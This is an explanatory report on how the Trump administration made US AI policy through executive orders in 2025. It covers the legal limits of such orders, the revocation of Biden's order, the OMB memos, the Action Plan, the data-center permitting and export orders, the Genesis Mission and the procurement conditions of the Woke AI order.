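# The Trump administration's use of executive orders for AI policy in 2025

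## What can an executive order do, and what did the January 2025 order change?

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal departments and agencies. Congress passed no general law on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025, so Donald Trump's administration made most of its AI policy through executive orders, which agencies carried out with powers and money they already had. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, did much of the work of shaping the orders. The orders covered how agencies use and buy AI, how fast companies can get permits for data centers, how the government applies AI to science, and how Washington should respond to state AI laws.

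### Where an order gets its force

The Constitution never mentions executive orders, and no statute (a law enacted by Congress) gives the president a general power to issue them. Still, the practice is widely accepted and dates back to George Washington. Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, that an order has legal force only if it draws on a power the president already has. That power may come from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's role, or from a statute in which Congress has delegated power to him. Orders about the military or foreign relations often rest on the Constitution, but orders about domestic policy, including most AI policy, can rarely rest on the Constitution alone.

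The leading case on what an executive order can do is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three (summarized by Annenberg Classroom). The majority could find no statute that authorized the seizure, even by implication, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power while writing a labor law in 1947. The majority also held that the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed does not give him the power to make them.

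Judges now rely more on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson than on the majority opinion. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the same subject. A president is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where outcomes are hard to predict. If he acts against Congress's will, he has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Truman had used none of the procedures Congress had set out. Congress has legislated very little on AI, so a president who wants to govern it by order has two fairly safe options. He can find an older statute broad enough to cover the order, or he can limit the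 order to how the government itself is run.

An executive order can direct how agencies use an appropriation (money that Congress has by law allowed an agency to spend) only as far as the underlying law permits, and it cannot create a new appropriation. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which restrict their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court struck the order down the next year. The judges reasoned that only Congress has the power to spend, and that Congress had not delegated the power to attach this condition to grants. The Attorney General had tried to save the order with a memo that read it narrowly, but the court declined to defer to his reading.

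An executive order also cannot repeal a statute. Congress once passed a law giving presidents a similar power, which let them cancel individual provisions of a bill after signing it, but the Supreme Court held that law unconstitutional in 1998.

The president has less power over private companies than over agencies, because he needs a statute that already gives the government some authority over them. He has more power over companies that sell to the government, but courts have limited that too. In 1996, an appeals court struck down an order that barred federal contracts with employers who hired permanent replacements for lawful strikers.

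### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Joe Biden also made AI policy by executive order. Much of his Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, assigned agencies tasks such as writing reports, developing guidelines and setting up an advisory board. He went further in Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), directing the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly, powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, where testers try to draw out dangerous behavior.

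Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster running continuously at that rate would reach the 10^26 threshold in just under twelve days.

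Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize defense contracts and allocate materials for national defense. Presidents have used the act for varied purposes. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat-processing plants running during the pandemic. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued in a brief that past presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises, that its definition of "national defense" is limited, and that Biden had turned it into a general power to regulate AI. The counterargument is that Biden asked for information, which is milder than controlling production, and that the Commerce Department already surveyed the defense industrial base. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence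 Models* (2024) to add the AI requirements to those survey regulations. The bureau had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and no court had ruled on whether the act authorized the requirements.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He used Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda and lists the AI order as item (ggg). Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI.

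Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, but many accounts credit Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later and which is the "January order" from here on. The mistake is easy to make because Trump wrote in section 1 of the January order that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". In section 5, however, he referred to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", as something already done. He confirmed in a March 17 letter to the Speaker of the House that 14148 was the revoking order.

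A president can revoke a predecessor's order immediately and without consulting anyone, unless Congress has written the order's content into a statute. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009.

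AI policy has already moved partway back toward Biden's approach. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, which asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order.

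### The January order, section by section

The January order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has six sections and takes up less than two pages. After a statement of purpose, it sets out its policy in one sentence, which says the United States will "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This policy binds nobody outside the government, but it matters because officials were to judge everything left over from Biden's order against it. Section 3 takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute.

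Section 4 gave Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser 180 days to submit a plan for achieving the policy. The deadline was July 22, and the White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23. The plan is a list of recommended federal actions and does not have the force of law.

*New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (Brookings, 2025) points out that canceling Biden's order did not cancel what agencies had done under it. A memo, contract or regulation stands until somebody withdraws it. In Section 5, Trump therefore told the same three advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under 14110 and identify any that conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, or propose doing so. The order allowed for proposals because an agency usually has to go through a public rulemaking before it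 can drop a finished regulation. In the meantime, officials were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

Some of Biden's AI policy fell outside this review or survived the first round of revocations. The list of 78 did not include his January 14, 2025 order on building AI data centers on federal land, which Trump revoked that July, or the national security memorandum on AI that grew out of Executive Order 14110. Trump asked his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. A 2015 emergency declaration on foreign cyberattacks, which Biden had amended through 14110, also stayed in force.

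### What the April memos kept and dropped

In its most concrete instruction, at the end of section 5, the January order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. OMB, the White House office whose memos tell agencies how to carry out orders, issued the replacements on April 3, 2025, ten days late.

OMB's memo on AI use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21, kept many of the Biden administration's requirements. Agencies must still appoint chief AI officers and publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. They must also still test high-stakes systems before deployment, assess their likely effects, and stop using any that fall short. Biden's OMB had put such systems into two classes, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting".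 Trump's OMB merged these into one, "high-impact", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memo gave agencies a year to document their compliance.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-review article by Friedler and Selbst, compares the old and new texts and shows the cuts most clearly. Friedler worked on the Biden memo, so this is partly an insider's account. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or let people opt out of such decisions. The new memo drops the words "equity" and "bias", and it removes election infrastructure and a range of education uses from the list of systems that agencies must presume to be high-impact. It is also about a third shorter, and Friedler and Selbst admit that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a cut changes policy or just shortens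 the text. They conclude that the policy on discrimination did change, and the evidence favors their reading. The old memo told agencies to reduce harmful bias whether or not it broke the law, while the new one addresses discrimination that is already illegal.

OMB's purchasing memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), changed less. It kept the emphasis on competition and on avoiding dependence on a single vendor. According to Brookings, the main additions were a ban on vendors training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, and a stronger push to buy American AI. Brookings also notes that both memos are limited because OMB can command agencies, but contractors are bound only by procurement regulations and their contracts.

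Much of the earlier policy survived partly because Congress had required it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, as OMB acknowledged in a footnote, so Trump could tell OMB to rewrite the memo but not to eliminate it altogether. A 2022 statute requires the inventories. Both administrations also worked under Executive Order 13960, which Trump issued at the end of his first term and neither president rescinded.

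Statute does not explain why OMB kept chief AI officers, a role created under Biden. OMB seems to have kept them because they suited the new aim, and their first job is now to promote AI within their agencies. Greg Barbaccia of OMB, quoted in a White House (2025) announcement, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", and an official senior enough to overcome both is useful to an administration that wants to move quickly. By contrast, no statute required the rights to notice and opt-out, and they did not help agencies adopt AI faster.

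### The closing clauses

Section 6 of the January order is a useful short guide to what an executive order cannot do. The section is boilerplate, and Executive Order 14148 ends with nearly the same text.

Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so if it conflicts with a statute, they must follow the statute. Their work is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", because the order provides no money. The lack of new money can be a problem. In June 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury to lead the creation of a clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for it, since the order relies on existing appropriations and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the coming year.

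Under the last clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. No citizen or company can use the order to sue if OMB misses a deadline by ten days or an agency never writes its plan. People harmed when an agency carries out an order can still sue, arguing that the agency's action violates a statute or the Constitution, which is how most legal fights over executive orders begin.

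### The AI orders of 2025

President Trump signed 218 executive orders on all subjects from January 20 to December 11, counting by serial number from 14148 to 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These are the main ones on AI.

| Date (2025) | Order | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | 14148, Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions | Revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, along with 77 other orders and memoranda |
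| January 23 | 14179, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (the January order) | Called for an action plan, a review of actions under 14110 and two revised OMB memos |
| April 23 | 14277, Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth | Set up a White House task force on AI education and a national student competition |
| July 23 | 14318, Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure | Told agencies to speed up permits for large data centers |
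| July 23 | 14319, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government (the Woke AI order) | Set conditions on the language models that agencies buy |
| July 23 | 14320, Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack | Created a Commerce Department program to promote packages of American AI hardware, models and applications abroad |
| September 30 | 14355, Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence | Directed health agencies to make more use of AI in childhood cancer research |
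| November 24 | 14363, Launching the Genesis Mission | Started a Department of Energy effort to use AI in science |
| December 11 | 14365, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (the December order) | Directed agencies to act against state AI laws that the administration finds too burdensome |

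## What did the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission achieve with existing powers and money?

Trump's January order called for an action plan but supplied no money or new legal powers to carry it out. OSTP asked the public for ideas in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 comments. Staff drafted the plan and sent it to federal agencies for corrections. It came out on July 23 under the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also national security adviser.

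The plan's main drafter was Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he described the plan as a catalog of steps that agencies could take over the next one to three years with "existing funding and statutory authorities". It therefore reads as a list of agency tasks, which Ball and his colleagues grouped under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The entry on exports, which IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes in full, is typical. It assigns the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies, and five other federal bodies to help close the deals.

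Agencies could start on the Action Plan's list immediately, but they could also ignore it, so Trump signed three executive orders the day the plan came out that turned parts of it into instructions. One was the Woke AI order, which covers the language models that agencies buy. The other two, on data centers and exports, show how much an administration can do with statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

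### Faster permits for data centers

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, plus the power lines, turbines, chips and other equipment they depend on. Almost any large AI data center would qualify, since a project only has to have a sponsor that has committed at least $500 million, add more than 100 megawatts of demand, or protect national security. Four cabinet secretaries can also designate other projects.

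The order directs agencies to make the fullest use of exceptions and shortcuts already in the law, but it does not grant any of these projects a permit.

Some of the shortcuts come from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes agencies study the environmental effects of a major federal action before taking it. An agency can skip the full study for a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally has no significant effect, and since 2023 agencies have been able to use each other's exclusions. Trump gave agencies ten days to list exclusions that could help data centers, and told the White House's environmental council to coordinate new ones. He also relied on a NEPA clause that exempts federal financial help when the agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. The order tells agencies to presume they have little control whenever their help covers less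 than half of a project's cost. Trump set the 50 percent threshold himself, without a figure from Congress, and a court could reject it.

FAST-41, part of a 2015 transportation law, set up a council that coordinates the permits a large project needs from different agencies and posts the schedule on a public dashboard. This coordination speeds up reviews without waiving them. Under the order, the council's director can first list a data center as a "transparency project", which makes its timetable public, and then give it full coverage if it is eligible.

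For land, Trump cited the Energy Department's powers over its own property, the main public lands statute, and the military's authority to lease out land. He also told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise regulations under the Clean Air Act and other laws. This is slower because it usually requires public rulemaking.

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute founded by Congress, lists the results as of August 27, 2026. QTS's expansion in Richmond became the first data center project covered by FAST-41, followed by the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for a first round of development. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees nuclear weapons, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina. The order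 deserves only part of the credit, because the department had named 16 candidate sites in April 2025, before the plan or the order existed.

The audit found no finished data center, delivered power or measured cut in permitting time that it could attribute to the plan. Thirteen months is a short time for projects of this size, and the Wilson Center blames the general difficulty of building in America more than the administration. Faster federal permitting helps only projects that need federal permits. Local governments control zoning, and utilities and regional grid operators control most connections to the grid. Power is the bottleneck industry leaders complain about most. The federal energy regulator has directed all six regional operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers, which may matter more than anything in the executive order.

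### Loans for AI exports

Ball was also the primary staff author of Executive Order 14320, the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). He later explained in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* that its main aim is to get American companies to build AI data centers in other countries. Many governments want their most sensitive AI work to run on their own soil. Many small data centers cost more to run than a few huge ones, but federal loans can cover some of the difference. Ball worried that taxpayers might subsidize a data center abroad that then ran Chinese models, so companies have to offer the "full stack": hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications.

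Commerce had 90 days to set up the program and did so in October 2025. The department evaluates proposals with other departments and designates the best as priority packages, which get priority access to federal financing. For that financing, the order cites three existing statutes covering loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, investments and political-risk insurance from the Development Finance Corporation, and feasibility studies by the Trade and Development Agency. An interagency group that Biden set up in 2024 under a 2019 law on commercial diplomacy coordinates the financing. The lenders gained no capital and can support a package only as far as their statutes allow.

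Commerce received 78 applications but had not publicly named any priority packages by August 27, 2026. The Export-Import Bank had launched an initiative called ExportAI, but the Wilson Center found no public financing commitment tied to such a package.

Ball blames some of the early confusion on his own drafting. The order asks for proposals from "consortia" of companies because he and his colleagues wanted to show foreign governments a simple menu of packages and knew that almost no firm could supply the whole stack alone. But a company such as Amazon works closely with Anthropic and also sells rival models through its cloud, so it was unclear which consortium it should join. Ball proposed letting individual firms apply if they could show they could deliver every layer. Companies had also hoped Commerce would clarify the definition of the stack, but it added to the confusion by asking them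 whether the definition needed clarifying.

The administration has less excuse here than with data centers. A financed deal requires a willing foreign government, but Commerce and its partner departments can decide for themselves which applications to back.

### The audit of 103 recommendations

The Wilson Center divided the plan into 103 recommendations and gave credit only for progress it could verify from public evidence. *One Year Later* (2026), from the trade outlet GovCIO Media, counts "more than 90" recommendations, so the total depends on how one splits them.

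| Status on August 27, 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

Altogether, 59 percent of the items were complete or partly complete. That figure could overstate progress, because "completed" means that an agency finished a public administrative output, such as a set of guidelines, whether or not it had any effect. It could also understate progress, because some of the 33 unverifiable items concern national security and agencies may have done that work in secret.

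The center found the most progress where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing an "administrative artifact". The Labor Department published a framework for AI literacy. The Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, negotiated access to commercial AI systems. By contrast, the plan's proposed financial market for computing power does not exist at the federal level, and the center found no new government-wide rule with the enforcement mechanisms the plan wanted for screening synthetic DNA orders.

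Even what agencies have produced can be hard to connect to results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's model-testing office, has published several evaluations of Chinese models, but there is no public record of agencies using the findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. Congress's auditors found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

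Some progress went well beyond paperwork, mostly where the government was buying AI for its own use. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for military personnel, in December 2025, and by June 2026 the department reported more than 1.5 million active users, according to GovCIO Media. A president can tell departments to adopt a tool, and they can pay for it from their existing budgets.

### The Genesis Mission

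The Genesis Mission is a harder test of government by executive order because it is too big for one agency to carry out with its spare capacity. Trump launched it on November 24, 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

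The core of the Genesis Mission is the American Science and Security Platform. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific datasets and robotic laboratories in one secure system. Researchers would use the data to train models for particular sciences. AI agents would then propose hypotheses, test them in simulations or automated experiments, and use the results to choose the next experiment.

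Trump split leadership of the mission between Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Wright builds and runs the platform, and he put Darío Gil, his under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, in charge of daily operations. Kratsios provides "general leadership" and brings in other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House coordinating body. Wright has direct authority over the department that owns the 17 national laboratories, but Kratsios has no such authority over the budgets of NASA or the National Institutes of Health. Under the order, he is to help agencies align their programs with the mission only "to the extent permitted by law".

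The order also sets a timetable.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | Wright sends Kratsios a list of at least 20 scientific challenges |
| February 22 (90 days) | Wright identifies available computing, storage and networks |
| March 24 (120 days) | Wright identifies the first datasets and models and plans how to add more |
| July 22 (240 days) | Wright reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities |
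| August 21 (270 days) | Wright seeks to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24 (1 year) | Wright sends the president the first annual report |

The department published 26 challenges in February, ranging from fusion power to nuclear cleanup, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the mission, argues in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that 26 is too many. It points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, and that most of the 26 challenges grew out of projects already under way at the laboratories. By November, the department had increased the number to 33. The increase is understandable, since each new challenge gives another laboratory or agency a reason to take part, but it also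 divides the same money among more challenges.

The department met the August 21 deadline, at least as Trump worded it. On June 24, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories designed with AI and supercomputers and made partly by 3D printing. Scientists had dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful flight tests in May. NNSA called it the first tangible demonstration of the platform and said developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. The vehicle is better evidence for AI-assisted design at the weapons laboratories than for a system that links all 17 of the department's laboratories.

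The department gave a broader demonstration on July 22, 30 days before the deadline. It showed the platform at a summit in Washington, in a video that played after several delays, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). About 278 research teams were to get access. GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research* describes the launch of the American Science Cloud, a shared platform for federal research, as central to the mission's expansion that summer. The order never defines "initial operating capability" and requires only that Wright "seek to demonstrate" one, so whether the department achieved it is partly a matter of judgment. A stricter test would be how many scientists use the platform for their everyday work. Gil named adoption by scientists as one measure of success when he testified to the House in December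 2025.

### Where the Genesis money came from

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the executive order commits no funding. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order, and the closing boilerplate repeats the condition.

Congress had already provided some money when Trump launched the Genesis Mission. More than four months earlier, in July 2025, he had signed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package passed through reconciliation. It gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models in science, mainly to clean and prepare data. It also gave the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million to apply AI to its work.

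The Department of Energy announced $320 million in AI awards in December 2025, mostly for national laboratories. In March 2026, it invited proposals for another $293 million (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). Even if all $265 million from the reconciliation law went to these two rounds, at least $348 million of the $613 million total came from other sources. According to IFP, most of the money came from the department's regular annual appropriations, including the Office of Science's budget of about $8 billion.

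Critics say the department relabeled existing research money. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, argues that it "recolored" older programs as Genesis in December. He believes it then took the March money from other research offices and made them compete to get it back. The relabeling claim is well supported, because Zhang also found that some of the December awards came from competitions that opened in 2024. The claim about the March money rests mostly on Lockwood's word, and in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. Still, when a budget stays roughly flat, money for a new priority has to come from an older one. Deborah Ross, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, welcomed the mission but pointed out that the administration had also proposed a 7 percent cut to the Office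 of Science and terminated billions of dollars in grants.

The larger sums that officials cite include pledges for future spending. In July 2026 Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than 15 agencies had promised research awards, datasets and facilities. Skinner reported for the research-policy group SSTI that the Defense Department said it was on track for over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. Most of the department's pledge was therefore for a budget year that had not yet begun.

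Companies have also contributed. Power Magazine's *DOE's 'Genesis Mission' Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity* lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among 24 organizations that signed agreements in December 2025. The Department of Energy put partner commitments at more than $800 million in July 2026, and by November the figure was $2.5 billion. The commitments are mostly computing time and access to models, which can't be used to pay researchers' salaries.

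By its first anniversary the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions, and a new supercomputer, Lux, was running at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The March call for proposals had drawn more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported that in October the department added $159 million in awards for the second, larger type of project. These figures measure activity, and it is too early to say whether American science has become more productive.

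Supporters can fairly reply that the order prompted action. The Biden administration proposed a similar program, FASST, which IFP says never got past the planning stage. The Trump administration announced awards within three weeks of the order, although some were older plans under a new name.

Getting more money has been harder. In February 2026, Gil declined to say what the mission would cost (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026). For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum technology, which would support the mission. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). A Senate draft in November would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis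 work across three existing offices, or 39 percent of the White House's request. As of late November, Congress had approved neither amount, and the department was running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was keeping the mission from having the impact it should. In June, he had said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that his efforts would last only if Congress increased research funding and passed a bipartisan law codifying the mission. Gil expects the work to take a decade, but without such a law the next president can end the mission with a single order.

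## How does the Woke AI order use federal purchasing to influence AI companies?

Executive Order 14319, the Woke AI order, attaches conditions to purchases that agencies already make, so it does not depend on new money from Congress. Trump signed it on July 23, 2025, the same day the administration released the Action Plan, which included a matching recommendation. Sacks designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had just won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, so the largest developers had reason to care about the order's conditions.

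In the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market, but that it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The order tells agency heads to buy large language models (LLMs), which answer users in ordinary language, only if companies developed them in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

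The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The ideological neutrality principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily find out about them. A federal employee can still ask for a socialist critique of a tax bill, for example. Trump also told OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing any value judgments they keep in their models.

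Trump's order defines DEI in AI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent the races and sexes, and discriminating by race or sex. The definition also covers incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Most of the order's legal problems come from this list of concepts, because it singles out ideas held by one side of a political debate.

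He gave three examples. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve pictures, although the order's requirements cover only models that generate language.

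On a call with reporters that day, Sacks said the General Services Administration (GSA) would write contract language requiring models to seek accuracy and not sacrifice it to ideological bias. He said that of the ideologies the administration had in mind, "really DEI is the main one".

### From the order to a contract

Trump gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, to tell agencies how to apply the principles. Russell Vought, OMB's director, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, three weeks late. Agencies then had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

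Vought bans no model by name. He mainly requires agencies to collect enough information to judge whether a model complies. When they buy an LLM, they must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the product
- user guides or similar resources
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

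Large developers already produce most of this for their commercial customers. For some uses, such as chatbots that serve the public, an agency may also request the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's question), details of content filters, any changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. In one such test, the tester compares the model's answers to pairs of matching prompts, for example about a Republican and a Democrat.

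Agencies must, where practicable, avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. This follows the order, in which Trump told OMB to avoid "over-prescription" and account for technical limitations. The law firm Crowell & Moring summed up the result in the title of a client alert, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

The memo is also much drier than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title. Vought also restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". He excluded AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration and models that agencies get under free open-source licenses, though agencies should still check those models. But he told agencies to apply the guidance to image and voice tools where practicable.

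Trump had allowed exceptions for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and weapons. Vought exempted these systems entirely, but encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them where they could. The exemption could matter a lot because the Defense Department spends more on AI than any other agency.

The order's main penalty is that a vendor must pay the "decommissioning costs" of removing its model if an agency terminates the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period. Trump did not define these costs. Vought did not mention them, but he told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment so that they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

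The Energy Department sent its contracting officers instructions on May 8, about two months after the deadline. The instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), direct them to add a standard clause to new AI contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones. The department excluded the contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories because it found the policy hard to apply to research. Much of the work on the Genesis Mission therefore falls outside the clause for now.

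### An invented example

Suppose the Labor Department buys a chatbot from a reseller in April 2026 to help its staff summarize research. An economist there asks whether raising the minimum wage causes job losses. The chatbot says flatly that it does not, and cites only studies that support that answer.

The department should already have the four required disclosures, and its contract should make compliance with the principles a condition of payment. The economist reports the answer through the procedure the department had to create by March 11, and she can also write to the vendor's inbox.

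Someone at the department must then decide whether the answer violated a principle, but Vought set no test or acceptable error rate. Economists disagree about the minimum wage, so an answer that hides the disagreement looks like a failure of truth-seeking. A breach of neutrality is harder to show, because the rule for developers covers judgments they encode intentionally, and one bad answer could be an accident. If the department had asked for the fuller disclosures, it could look for a pattern in the system prompt and the results of the paired prompts.

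If the department finds a violation, it asks the reseller to correct it. The reseller probably cannot retrain someone else's model, but it may be able to add an instruction to present conflicting evidence, or ask the developer for help. If the fix works, the contract continues. If the reseller refuses to act, the department can terminate the contract and, under the order, charge the reseller for removing the chatbot. On paper, then, a vendor would not lose a contract over a single slanted answer.

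### The First Amendment dispute

The government cannot outlaw a viewpoint, but it has wide freedom to choose what it buys. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, notes that it may even send a message through its spending. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, responded to the order by pointing out that the Supreme Court has held that the government cannot use its spending to control what contractors say outside the contract. In a related 2013 case about grants, the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

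The order's effect outside government therefore depends largely on whether a company can change its model for federal users alone. A company can easily give those users a different system prompt, but retraining is harder to confine to them because companies often serve the same model to everyone. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) warns that a student asking ChatGPT about climate change would probably get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets. If the company had retrained the model to please the administration, the contract would also have affected the answers the public gets.

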